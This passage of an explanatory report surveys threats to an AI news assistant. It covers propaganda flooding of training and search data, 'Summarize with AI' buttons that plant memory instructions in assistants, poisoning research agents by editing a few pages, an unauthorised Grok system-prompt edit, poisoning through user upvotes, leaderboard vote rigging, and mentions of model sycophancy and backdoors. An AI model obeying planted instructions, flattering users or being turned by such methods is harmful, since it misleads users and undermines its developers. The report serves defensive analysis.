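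Volume alone was not enough, because developers remove duplicates and filter for quality, and crawlers miss some pages. Several sites in Glassbridge, a Chinese influence operation, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so its archive contains only empty pages for those sites. Even a model that has memorised an article may call its claim false when asked.

Developers can filter such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on the multilingual model of that name, describes removing EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network, and filtering Russian text by topic. The model's developers knew of no earlier model whose training data had been filtered this way. The news company can't do the same for a model it downloaded, but it can filter the articles it collects for retraining.

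### What later tests found

Later tests disagree because they measure different things. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, including answers that neither repeated nor refuted the claim. The March figure on the same measure was 52%, so the rate more than halved in two months if the claims were equally difficult.

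In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine. Nearly one answer in five cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. The rate varied little with the language of the question. ISD found Russian sources in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for German and French. A citation can be legitimate, for instance when the user asks what the Russian government says, so this rate doesn't measure how many answers were false.

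In a January 2026 audit, the Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome tested six models on seven Russian narratives in three languages. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reports that the Western models were mostly accurate. DeepSeek supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven Russian-language answers (29%), and Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, did so in six of seven (86%). In one case Alice produced an accurate answer and then replaced it with a refusal, which points to controls by its developer rather than a flood of web pages.

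The German broadcaster NDR found much less when it tested chatbots for citations of the Pravda network. The chatbots named the network as a source in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. NDR also counted more than 800,000 articles on the German Pravda site over three years, an average of roughly 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a larger study, *AI Manipulation*, by Miller and his co-authors. They collected 3,000 answers from five models about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation. About one answer in six supported the stories. Another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. One critic, in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go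 along with leading questions but says this doesn't prove that Russia designed the websites for AI. The criticism is fair on intent. The stories were also close to an ideal data void, since much of the material came from a single outlet that had made it up.

In August, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and large search engines 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". This is encouraging because the claims were new, but 30 questions are too few to show how often the chatbots fail.

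Researchers chose the questions in all of these tests. Visits from chatbot links give a rough measure of ordinary use. In the last quarter of 2025, chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sites under EU sanctions, according to an analysis reported by 24 Kanal. ChatGPT sent RT about 88,000 visits, compared with hundreds of millions from other sources. The effect can be larger for a small site such as News Pravda, which got almost a tenth of its referrals from Claude. These figures don't count people who read a chatbot's summary without clicking a link.

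### Planted recommendations

Companies use similar methods to sell things. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing and arranging web content so that AI assistants find and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 companies that offer it. Much of this is ordinary marketing, and a bank isn't attacking anyone by describing its accounts clearly. It becomes information noise when the bank publishes a hundred "independent" comparisons under other names, so that its own claims crowd out real reviews.

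Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already written. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may still favour the company weeks later.

In 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including one security vendor, and free software made the buttons easy to add. This is prompt injection rather than noise, since one click can be enough. The figure counts attempts, not successes. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported cases in Copilot. Users can usually delete the entry from the assistant's list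 of memories, if they think to check it.

A seller may not need to flood an AI system with pages to mislead it. Hal Triedman and two colleagues at Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which read many pages before writing a report. Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents* reports that these agents often relied on a few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for an entire topic, however the user phrased the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages led them to recommend products that do not exist. Reading more widely would make an assistant harder to mislead with one edit but easier to flood.

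### Ranking sources and declining to answer

The news company could rank sources by their record of accuracy instead of by how many pages agree. The simplest version is to block known propaganda sites, which DFRLab notes works immediately for search results, without retraining. Sadeghi and Blachez object that the network keeps adding domains and that its claims also appear on the sites it copies. An approved list solves the problem of new domains, because they start outside it. But it also excludes small local outlets, which may be the only ones to report a local event, so it creates new data voids.

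Propaganda can also reach the assistant through sites it treats as reliable. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections users add to posts on X. A filter that blocks Pravda but allows Wikipedia would let some of the same claims through.

Counting original sources instead of pages would help more. The Pravda sites mostly republish existing material, and NDR traced 80% of the German site's sources to Telegram channels, so hundreds of articles may repeat a single claim from one channel. The assistant could group these articles and treat them as one source. Attackers can make the common origin harder to find by having a language model rewrite each copy.

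In a real data void, better ranking can't help because there are no better sources to rank, and the safest answer is that no reliable source has confirmed the claim. Some tests discourage that answer. NewsGuard's measure of failure to counter a claim includes responses that decline to judge, so a chatbot that always declined would have a failure rate of 100% without ever repeating a falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query falls into a void, and work with news organisations to fill likely gaps in advance.

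Attackers can also exploit an assistant's refusal to answer. If a true story has little coverage, attackers who want it suppressed can publish contradictory versions until the assistant refuses to report it. The assistant should therefore still describe what its most reliable source reported and say how limited the evidence is.

Limits on requests don't stop this kind of flood, because the attacker never sends the company any requests. A limit on how many search results can come from one owner would be more useful, but the company would have to know who owns each site. It took a French government agency to identify the owner of the Pravda sites.

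## Manipulating opinion through AI, and manipulating AI through opinion

A network of websites reaches readers only through the answers an assistant bases on the network's articles. Someone who controls the assistant can change its answers directly, and people without that control can still use a language model to run fake accounts that argue with readers. Both methods use an AI system to try to influence human opinion.

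Attackers can also use opinion to manipulate AI. The news company retrains its assistant on users' ratings, so a group can change the model by rating dishonestly. Other campaigns try to change what people think about AI itself, for instance by turning a town against a data centre.

Only dishonest rating is clearly an attack on a model. Writing propaganda comments with ChatGPT does not change ChatGPT, and neither does campaigning against a data centre.

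### Steering an assistant in order to steer its users

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) warns that companies that build persuasive models could tilt public contests by choosing which positions the models argue for. Anyone who gains control of a widely used assistant without its owner's permission could do the same.

The argument has four premises. The steering has to go unnoticed, people have to consult the assistant on contested matters, its answers have to change what they believe, and the change has to last. A rough formula combines them:

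average shift in opinion = q × e × r

Here q is the share of the public who ask about the subject before anyone corrects the steering, e is the average shift among those who ask, and r is the share of that shift that remains on the day it matters. If any one of them is small, the effect is small.

### How people noticed the change to Grok

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes a statement from xAI that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics.

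xAI reversed the change. It said that whoever made it had got round the company's review process for such edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not disclose what happened to the people responsible. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and that it has since published Grok's instructions on GitHub.

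The incident shows that an insider could affect every user of Grok on X at once by editing one block of text, without changing the weights. It is weaker evidence that steering can go unnoticed, because people noticed within hours. However, they noticed because the edit was clumsy. If Grok had given a slanted answer only to people who asked about South Africa, the baseball podcast would not have noticed. The known cases are only the ones that somebody spotted, so they can't show how many subtle ones there have been.

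Publishing the instructions helps if the published copy is the one in use, but it would not reveal a bias in the model's weights. Even when an edit is known, it can be unclear whether it caused a particular answer. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll that month, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was the cause.

If xAI's management had ordered the edit, users would have received the same answers, but it would not have been a security breach, because security protects a system's owner.

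### What the experiments measured

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research indicating that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, partly about politics, and that X users bring Grok into public arguments. These figures don't show how many people ask about any one dispute, which is what q measures.

The evidence on whether the answers change minds is much better. In December 2025 the journals Science and Nature each published a large study. In the Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The model was told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control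 group that had no such conversation.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, and GPT-4.5 shifted them by 10.5. Judging from the reported differences, reading a 200-word message by a model, without a conversation, shifted opinions by about 7 points. That figure may be a better estimate of the news assistant's effect, since its users mostly ask one question and read one answer.

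The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model about the person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Using ten times as much computation to train a model added about 1.6 points.

A cheaper method worked better for small models. A second model, trained to predict which replies persuade most, chose the reply to send from several candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a leading commercial model from August 2024. An attacker can run a model of that size privately, where no developer can monitor it.

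### Persuasion and false claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using a model with web search that they validated against professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of settings would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% would be false.

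When researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues are consistent with this, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

Their participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). This supports the premise that steering can go unnoticed, at least by the person reading the answer. David Rand, a senior author on both December papers, points out in comments on AIhub that an argument built on accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. A steered news assistant could therefore mislead readers and still pass every fact-check.

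Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the Nature study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in which 2,306 Americans stated before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. The conversation slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate, and had a larger effect on those who opposed that candidate. The researchers found similar effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

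Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, attributes this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. An attacker who pushes a chatbot towards one side may therefore add errors unintentionally.

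### Against human experts, and after ten months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues next compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Across four experiments, they ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The table covers the experiments on political attitudes, and its second column shows the shift each group of persuaders achieved compared with a chat about something unrelated.

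| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the coaching let them study the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

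The effects faded considerably. In the Science study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

The experiment that came closest to measuring behaviour used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence in the pound, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

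### From paid surveys to real elections

All these people had agreed to take part in a paid study, and those in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Both Hackenburg papers acknowledge that few people may choose to spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. The 2026 paper adds that exposure to messages varies much more than their persuasiveness, so a mediocre message that reaches millions can matter more than a brilliant one that reaches thousands. None of these experiments measured how anyone voted.

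The formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose one adult in ten asks a steered assistant about a referendum, one written answer moves each of them by 7 points, and 40% of the shift remains a month later:

0.1 × 7 × 0.4 = 0.28 points out of 100

The share of people who ask is invented, and the 40% comes from conversations rather than single answers. An effect of this size would rarely decide a vote, although many referendums are close. The estimate would rise if people consulted the assistant repeatedly and the effects added up, but the researchers have not tested whether they do.

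The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs a lasting change in average opinion. An attacker who wants to cause a bank run needs only a few thousand depositors to believe a false answer for one afternoon. The argument about steering is therefore stronger for sudden panics than for elections, if the attacker controls the assistant at the right moment.

### Fake people and AI swarms

Most people who want to sway public opinion don't control a popular AI assistant, but they can use a language model to create fake online personas. Organisers of such campaigns used to hire workers to run each account. A model can now write the posts and hold the conversations.

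A *Science* article of January 2026 describes the most advanced form of opinion manipulation as an AI swarm. Its preprint, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for groups of cooperating AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. A conventional bot network is fairly easy to find because it posts the same slogan from many accounts. A swarm could give each account its own personality and history, and change its arguments when one fails. People might then believe that a view is common because many apparently unconnected accounts express it.

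Schroeder and colleagues describe a danger more than an observed event, and write that the effect of swarms is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms a plausible near-future development whose full capabilities are "emerging rather than entrenched". It notes that gaps in training data may make fully automated campaigns harder in some African languages.

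### What AI companies have shut down

Companies that run commercial models can see how propagandists use them, and some publish what they find. They often grade a campaign on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. A Category One campaign is active on a single platform and does not spread. A Category Two campaign is active on several platforms but still has no real audience. In Category Three, some of the material has reached authentic communities. The table draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and two OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

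| Operators, according to the AI company | What they built | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency working for paying clients (Anthropic) | About 70 fake news sites, more than 300 X accounts and 8,913 articles | Little engagement | Two |
| An Istanbul technology company, mainly targeting Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No spread to real communities | Two |
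| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions (Anthropic) | Campaign plans, invented personas and paid promotion | Spread by channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Operators in Russia promoting a supposed research institute (OpenAI) | Social media posts, a website and a dozen Telegram channels | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most channels | Low Three |
| Chinese-linked accounts criticising US tariffs and technology policy (OpenAI) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement on most posts | One |

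The French operation had no fixed politics and rewrote the same news story with opposite slants for different audiences, under the names of invented journalists. The Malaysian operation used census data and voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. A dashboard its operators had written recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure.

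Campaigns did better when they already had an audience. Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RIA Novosti. The matching material it found ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text read on air. The model served as an editor, and the outlets' existing followers provided the reach. This fits the point that exposure matters more than the quality of each message.

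The low reach figures are evidence that cheap AI text doesn't automatically change public opinion. But they come from campaigns that the companies caught, some of them early. OpenAI can't see what people do with models on their own computers, and it reports that China's strategy for such operations emphasises locally run Chinese models. The companies also have a commercial interest in announcing that they stopped an operation before it did much harm.

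Human view counts are also an incomplete measure, because a page that almost nobody reads can still reach the news assistant, as the Pravda network's pages reached other chatbots. The French operation designed its articles to rank well in search engines.

### Fabricated pictures for voters

Image generators let these campaigns illustrate their claims cheaply. The Chinese-linked accounts asked ChatGPT for political cartoons showing President Trump but not Xi Jinping. One of the X accounts that posted this material also shared a cartoon showing the Philippine president, Marcos, taking drugs. An earlier Chinese-linked operation had spread a video on the same theme. Anthropic describes AI-generated portraits for fake commentators, and forged documents that a Russian-linked actor made from the original design files of the Central African Republic's government.

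Few of these pictures are meant to pass as photographs of real events. A cartoon works as an argument or an insult, and viewers know that somebody drew it. A forged document or a realistic video makes a factual claim, so it can do more damage in the days before a vote, when there is little time to check it. The takedown reports record views and shares, which don't show whether a picture changed anyone's vote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, so what a false video appears to prove may matter more than its format.

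### How ratings become training data

Organised accounts can also turn to the model itself. The news company stores each rating with its question and answer, and uses them for preference training. One common method works with the quantity

r(x, y) = log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )

where π_old(y | x) is the chance that the model gave answer y to question x before the training, and π_new(y | x) is the chance afterwards. If an answer's chance doubles from 10% to 20%, r is about 0.69. Training pushes r up for answers that users liked and down for those they disliked. It also includes a term that limits how far the model as a whole moves from the old one.

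Developers have usually considered user ratings a fairly safe channel. Users can only rate the model's answers, not write them, and thousands of honest ratings should outweigh a few dishonest ones. Preference training is also thought to change a model's tone more than its knowledge.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested these assumptions. Their attacker is an ordinary user who words questions so that the model sometimes produces a chosen falsehood, then upvotes it. The model has to be genuinely undecided for this to work well. If p is the chance of the false answer and the attacker upvotes it every time, then in a simplified model with only two possible answers the push towards the falsehood is proportional to

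p × (1 − p)

The push that upvotes give toward a false answer is zero if the model never gives that answer, because there is nothing to upvote, or if it always does, because there is nothing left to learn. The push is about 25 times as strong when the model has a 50% chance of giving the false answer as when it has a 1% chance.

### False knowledge from upvotes

Hillel and colleagues trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. They tested it with multiple-choice questions that contained none of the attacker's wording. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had phrased the questions. For false financial news, such as a sharp fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed,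 so a company's usual checks would not have caught the attack.

Honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in poisoned pretraining data, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as the news assistant does. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings, it went back to its old answers about the animal and the financial news. With 5,000, half of the data, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Direct preference optimisation, another common training method, also produced much smaller effects, reported as 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these comparable to their main results, which seems an overstatement.

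Insecure programming was the exception: after 200 malicious ratings, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned. If so, organised accounts would find it hard to make the news assistant say that a particular bank has failed. They might more easily make its answers about the bank vague or evasive, since every assistant already gives evasive answers sometimes.

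The team simulated the ratings and did not attack a live service. A commercial developer may filter feedback before using it, and nobody outside the company knows how well the filtering works. Ratings can also make a model worse without any attacker. Hillel and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them.

The news company could use at most five ratings from any one user, so that 200 malicious ratings would take 40 accounts. That would stop a lone user, but the operation in Malaysia ran about a thousand accounts and gave each a warm-up period to make it look real. A better check would be to ignore ratings on conversations in which the user dictated what the answer should contain. Before each release, the company could also ask the old and new models the same open questions about banks, elections and other likely targets,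 and look for answers that had changed without a change in the news.

### Rigged leaderboards

Votes also influence which models people choose. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of its type, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates a score for each model from all the votes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores. On the scale familiar from chess ratings,

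P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose two models, A and B, have met 10,000 times and won 5,000 each, which gives them equal scores. If an attacker adds 500 votes for A, A has 5,500 wins to B's 5,000 and leads by about 17 points. That lead can move A up several places where many good models have nearly the same score.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names to make vote manipulation difficult, so an attacker has to recognise a model from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and several universities, estimated that an attacker could change the ranking with about a thousand votes if the site had no defences against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examined how an attacker could promote one model by adding strategically chosen votes. Its researchers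 had warned the site in September 2024.

Both teams simulated the attack on copies of past votes, without changing the live ranking. Their results show a weakness but are not evidence that any company has cheated. The Google team also worked with the site's developers on defences, including logins and tests to exclude bots, which it expects to make an attack much more expensive.

An attacker who rigs a leaderboard can determine which model a company downloads without changing any model's weights. If the news company picks its next starting model from the top of a ranking, an attacker could raise the rank of a model that contains a backdoor. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face probably did something similar when they inflated its downloads and likes.

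### Covert campaigns about AI

Some influence operations now target the AI industry. The best-documented campaign is one OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Their accounts on X posted these with links to real news stories about electricity prices.

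The accounts in the tariff campaign had links to a group of X accounts that, from late 2025, falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. Most of this group had few or no followers, and OpenAI found no evidence that any account with a large real audience repeated the claim. It also found no meaningful spread of the data centre material.

In August 2026 X announced that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations, according to Axios's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). About 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy. The headline is much stronger than this evidence. The same article cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. It would be surprising if 200 accounts had caused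 much of that.

OpenAI and X also have a stake in the matter, since OpenAI depends on data centres, as does the AI company run by X's owner, Musk. Richards (2026) argues in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that talk of foreign influence makes it easier to dismiss real opponents. His example is Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, who said he had "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. O'Leary later said he had no evidence for this and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

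Some people also promote AI covertly. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) quotes a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, the non-profit arm of a political fundraising group that supports the industry. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Two influencers labelled their posts as advertisements without naming the sponsor. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, but WIRED's reporter learned of the scheme when an agency invited her to take part, and other people who received similar offers confirmed it.

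The evidence for other campaigns is more circumstantial. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes more than a dozen conservative accounts that attacked a US bill on AI in nearly identical words within 27 hours, two of them with the same spelling mistake. A similar burst of posts later attacked a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. The pattern makes coordination likely. Johnston suspects that a public relations firm paid for the posts, but he infers this from their wording and timing. Tech Policy Press also describes non-profit groups that support data centres without disclosing their staff or funding.

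There is no good evidence that the foreign campaigns or the industry's changed public opinion. A paid video from someone viewers already follow probably reaches more real people than a comment from a new account with no followers, but the reports on both kinds of campaign focus on who was behind them rather than on their effects.

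## How these attacks fit the known categories of AI security threat

Standards bodies and security groups have published several schemes for classifying threats to AI, and these often classify the same attack differently because they use different criteria. In July 2026, for example, an intruder broke into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the code that processed it. There is no evidence that the intruder poisoned any model. The break-in counts as an attack on data if attacks are classified by what the attacker supplies, and as an attack on software if they are classified by the flaw.

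### What each scheme sorts by

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into predictive and generative. Predictive AI assigns an input to a category, as a spam filter does, or estimates a number, and generative AI produces new content such as text. They then sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be to undermine a system's availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the system if it is generative. Supply chain attacks have their own heading, although a supply chain is a route of attack rather than a goal.

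Vassilev and colleagues' index lists some attacks under several goals because one technique can serve more than one. Prompt injection by the user appears under all four goals for generative AI, and indirect prompt injection appears under three. They also distinguish attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's access and knowledge. Their edition dates from March 2025. In November 2026 NIST's website listed no newer edition, only a notice about an error on one page of the index.

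MITRE organises ATLAS by what an attacker does. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, each the aim of a single step in an attack, such as gathering information, getting in, staying in or causing damage. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, and a whole attack moves through several tactics.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue now has a new release every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). The July release added a technique for altering the logic that builds a model's prompt, which covers rigged chat templates. Pillar Security had demonstrated that attack in 2025, so an attack may be possible even if the catalogue doesn't list it. MITRE also runs ATT&CK, a larger catalogue of ordinary intrusions. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so the two catalogues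 increasingly overlap.

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a new Top 10 list of weaknesses that developers should fix in applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). The list maps its entries to NIST's categories, ATLAS and a separate OWASP list for agents. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoning and requests that use too many resources. The last four entries are misinformation, exposure of a model's hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical form in which systems store text for searching, and careless handling of model output. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* attributes the changes partly to the growing use of agents and of systems that search documents before they answer.

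These entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a technique, misinformation is a harm, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires, is a design mistake. No entry names hardware, which is acceptable in a list meant to tell developers where to start. In the announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security firm that backs the project, says this is the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. This fits the evidence from OpenClaw, where much of the damage came from broad permissions.

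China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, sorts risks by their origin. Some are inherent in the technology, such as flaws in a model or its data, and others come from how people use it, such as fraud. Because the framework covers risk in general, it can group accidents with attacks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, divides threats into digital, physical and political security, by where the harm falls. It deals mainly with people who use AI to attack others, so it has an obvious category for propaganda, while NIST's taxonomy does not.

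### Where each channel belongs

The table places the seven threat channels in the NIST and MITRE schemes. A question mark means that the fit is doubtful.

| Threat channel | Nearest NIST category | Property harmed | Stage of the system's life | Nearest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Supply chain attack for tampered model files (?); otherwise none | All three | Any, mainly release and use | AI Supply Chain Compromise; Exploit Public-Facing Application |
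| Hidden instructions | Indirect prompt injection | All three | Use | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Poisoned data and altered weights | Data, targeted, backdoor or model poisoning | Mainly integrity | Training and release | Training Data Poisoning; Poison AI Model |
| Hardware faults and leaks | Model poisoning for flipped weights (?) | All three | Use; manufacture for Trojans | Poison AI Model for flipped weights (?); Exfiltration via Cyber Means for leaks (?); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Hardware for Trojans |
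| False images | Evasion (?) | Integrity (?) | Use | Evade AI Model (?) |
| Information noise | Energy-latency attack for costly requests (?); indirect prompt injection for search results (?); data poisoning once a model trains on the pages | Availability or integrity | Use, sometimes training | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data; Denial of AI Service; AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning for search results (?) |
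| Opinion | Data poisoning for ratings; none for readers (?) | Integrity for ratings; none for readers (?) | Use, then training | Training Data Poisoning for ratings; Societal Harm for readers (?) |

Software flaws fit poorly into NIST's taxonomy because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI to ordinary cybersecurity. But when a supplier adds malicious code to a model, they count that as model poisoning. A pickle file with a hidden command and unchanged weights doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the attacker has tampered with the file but the model inside it gives the same answers as before.

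A timing leak is hard to classify for a similar reason. An attacker who learns users' questions by measuring delays achieves one of the attacker goals NIST lists, compromising privacy, but does so through the platform. The ATLAS technique in the table is a general heading for theft by conventional means, and its entry refers to ATT&CK for details.

It is unclear how false images fit the known categories. The NIST index lists evasion only under predictive AI, and MITRE likewise marks Evade AI Model as a threat to predictive AI. The news assistant is generative, but Vassilev and colleagues note that people also use generative models for predictive tasks. When a user asks which city a photograph shows, the assistant is in effect classifying it, so evasion is a reasonable label for a picture altered to make the assistant name the wrong city.

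A fabricated photograph is harder to classify. If an assistant accurately describes a fake photograph of a crowd outside a bank, the model has worked correctly, but the assistant as a whole has failed, because the company built it to report real events. The attack therefore violates the integrity of the whole system but not of the model. MITRE's description of Evade AI Model includes deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data. An identity check expects authentic data, but an assistant that accepts any photograph from anyone arguably doesn't, so this attack may not fit the category.

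Requests that make a model waste time and power are hard to classify because the index lists these energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI. The attacks are not specific to prediction, and a generative model that writes long replies is a more obvious target.

### Noise added inside the chip

In Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, the photograph and the model are both clean. The attack uses one faint pattern that misleads many image classifiers when someone adds it to almost any picture. If v is the pattern, the system computes

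f(x + v; w)

instead of f(x; w). Defenders usually look for such patterns in the picture as it arrives from the camera. The researchers therefore added the pattern later, in the accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic.

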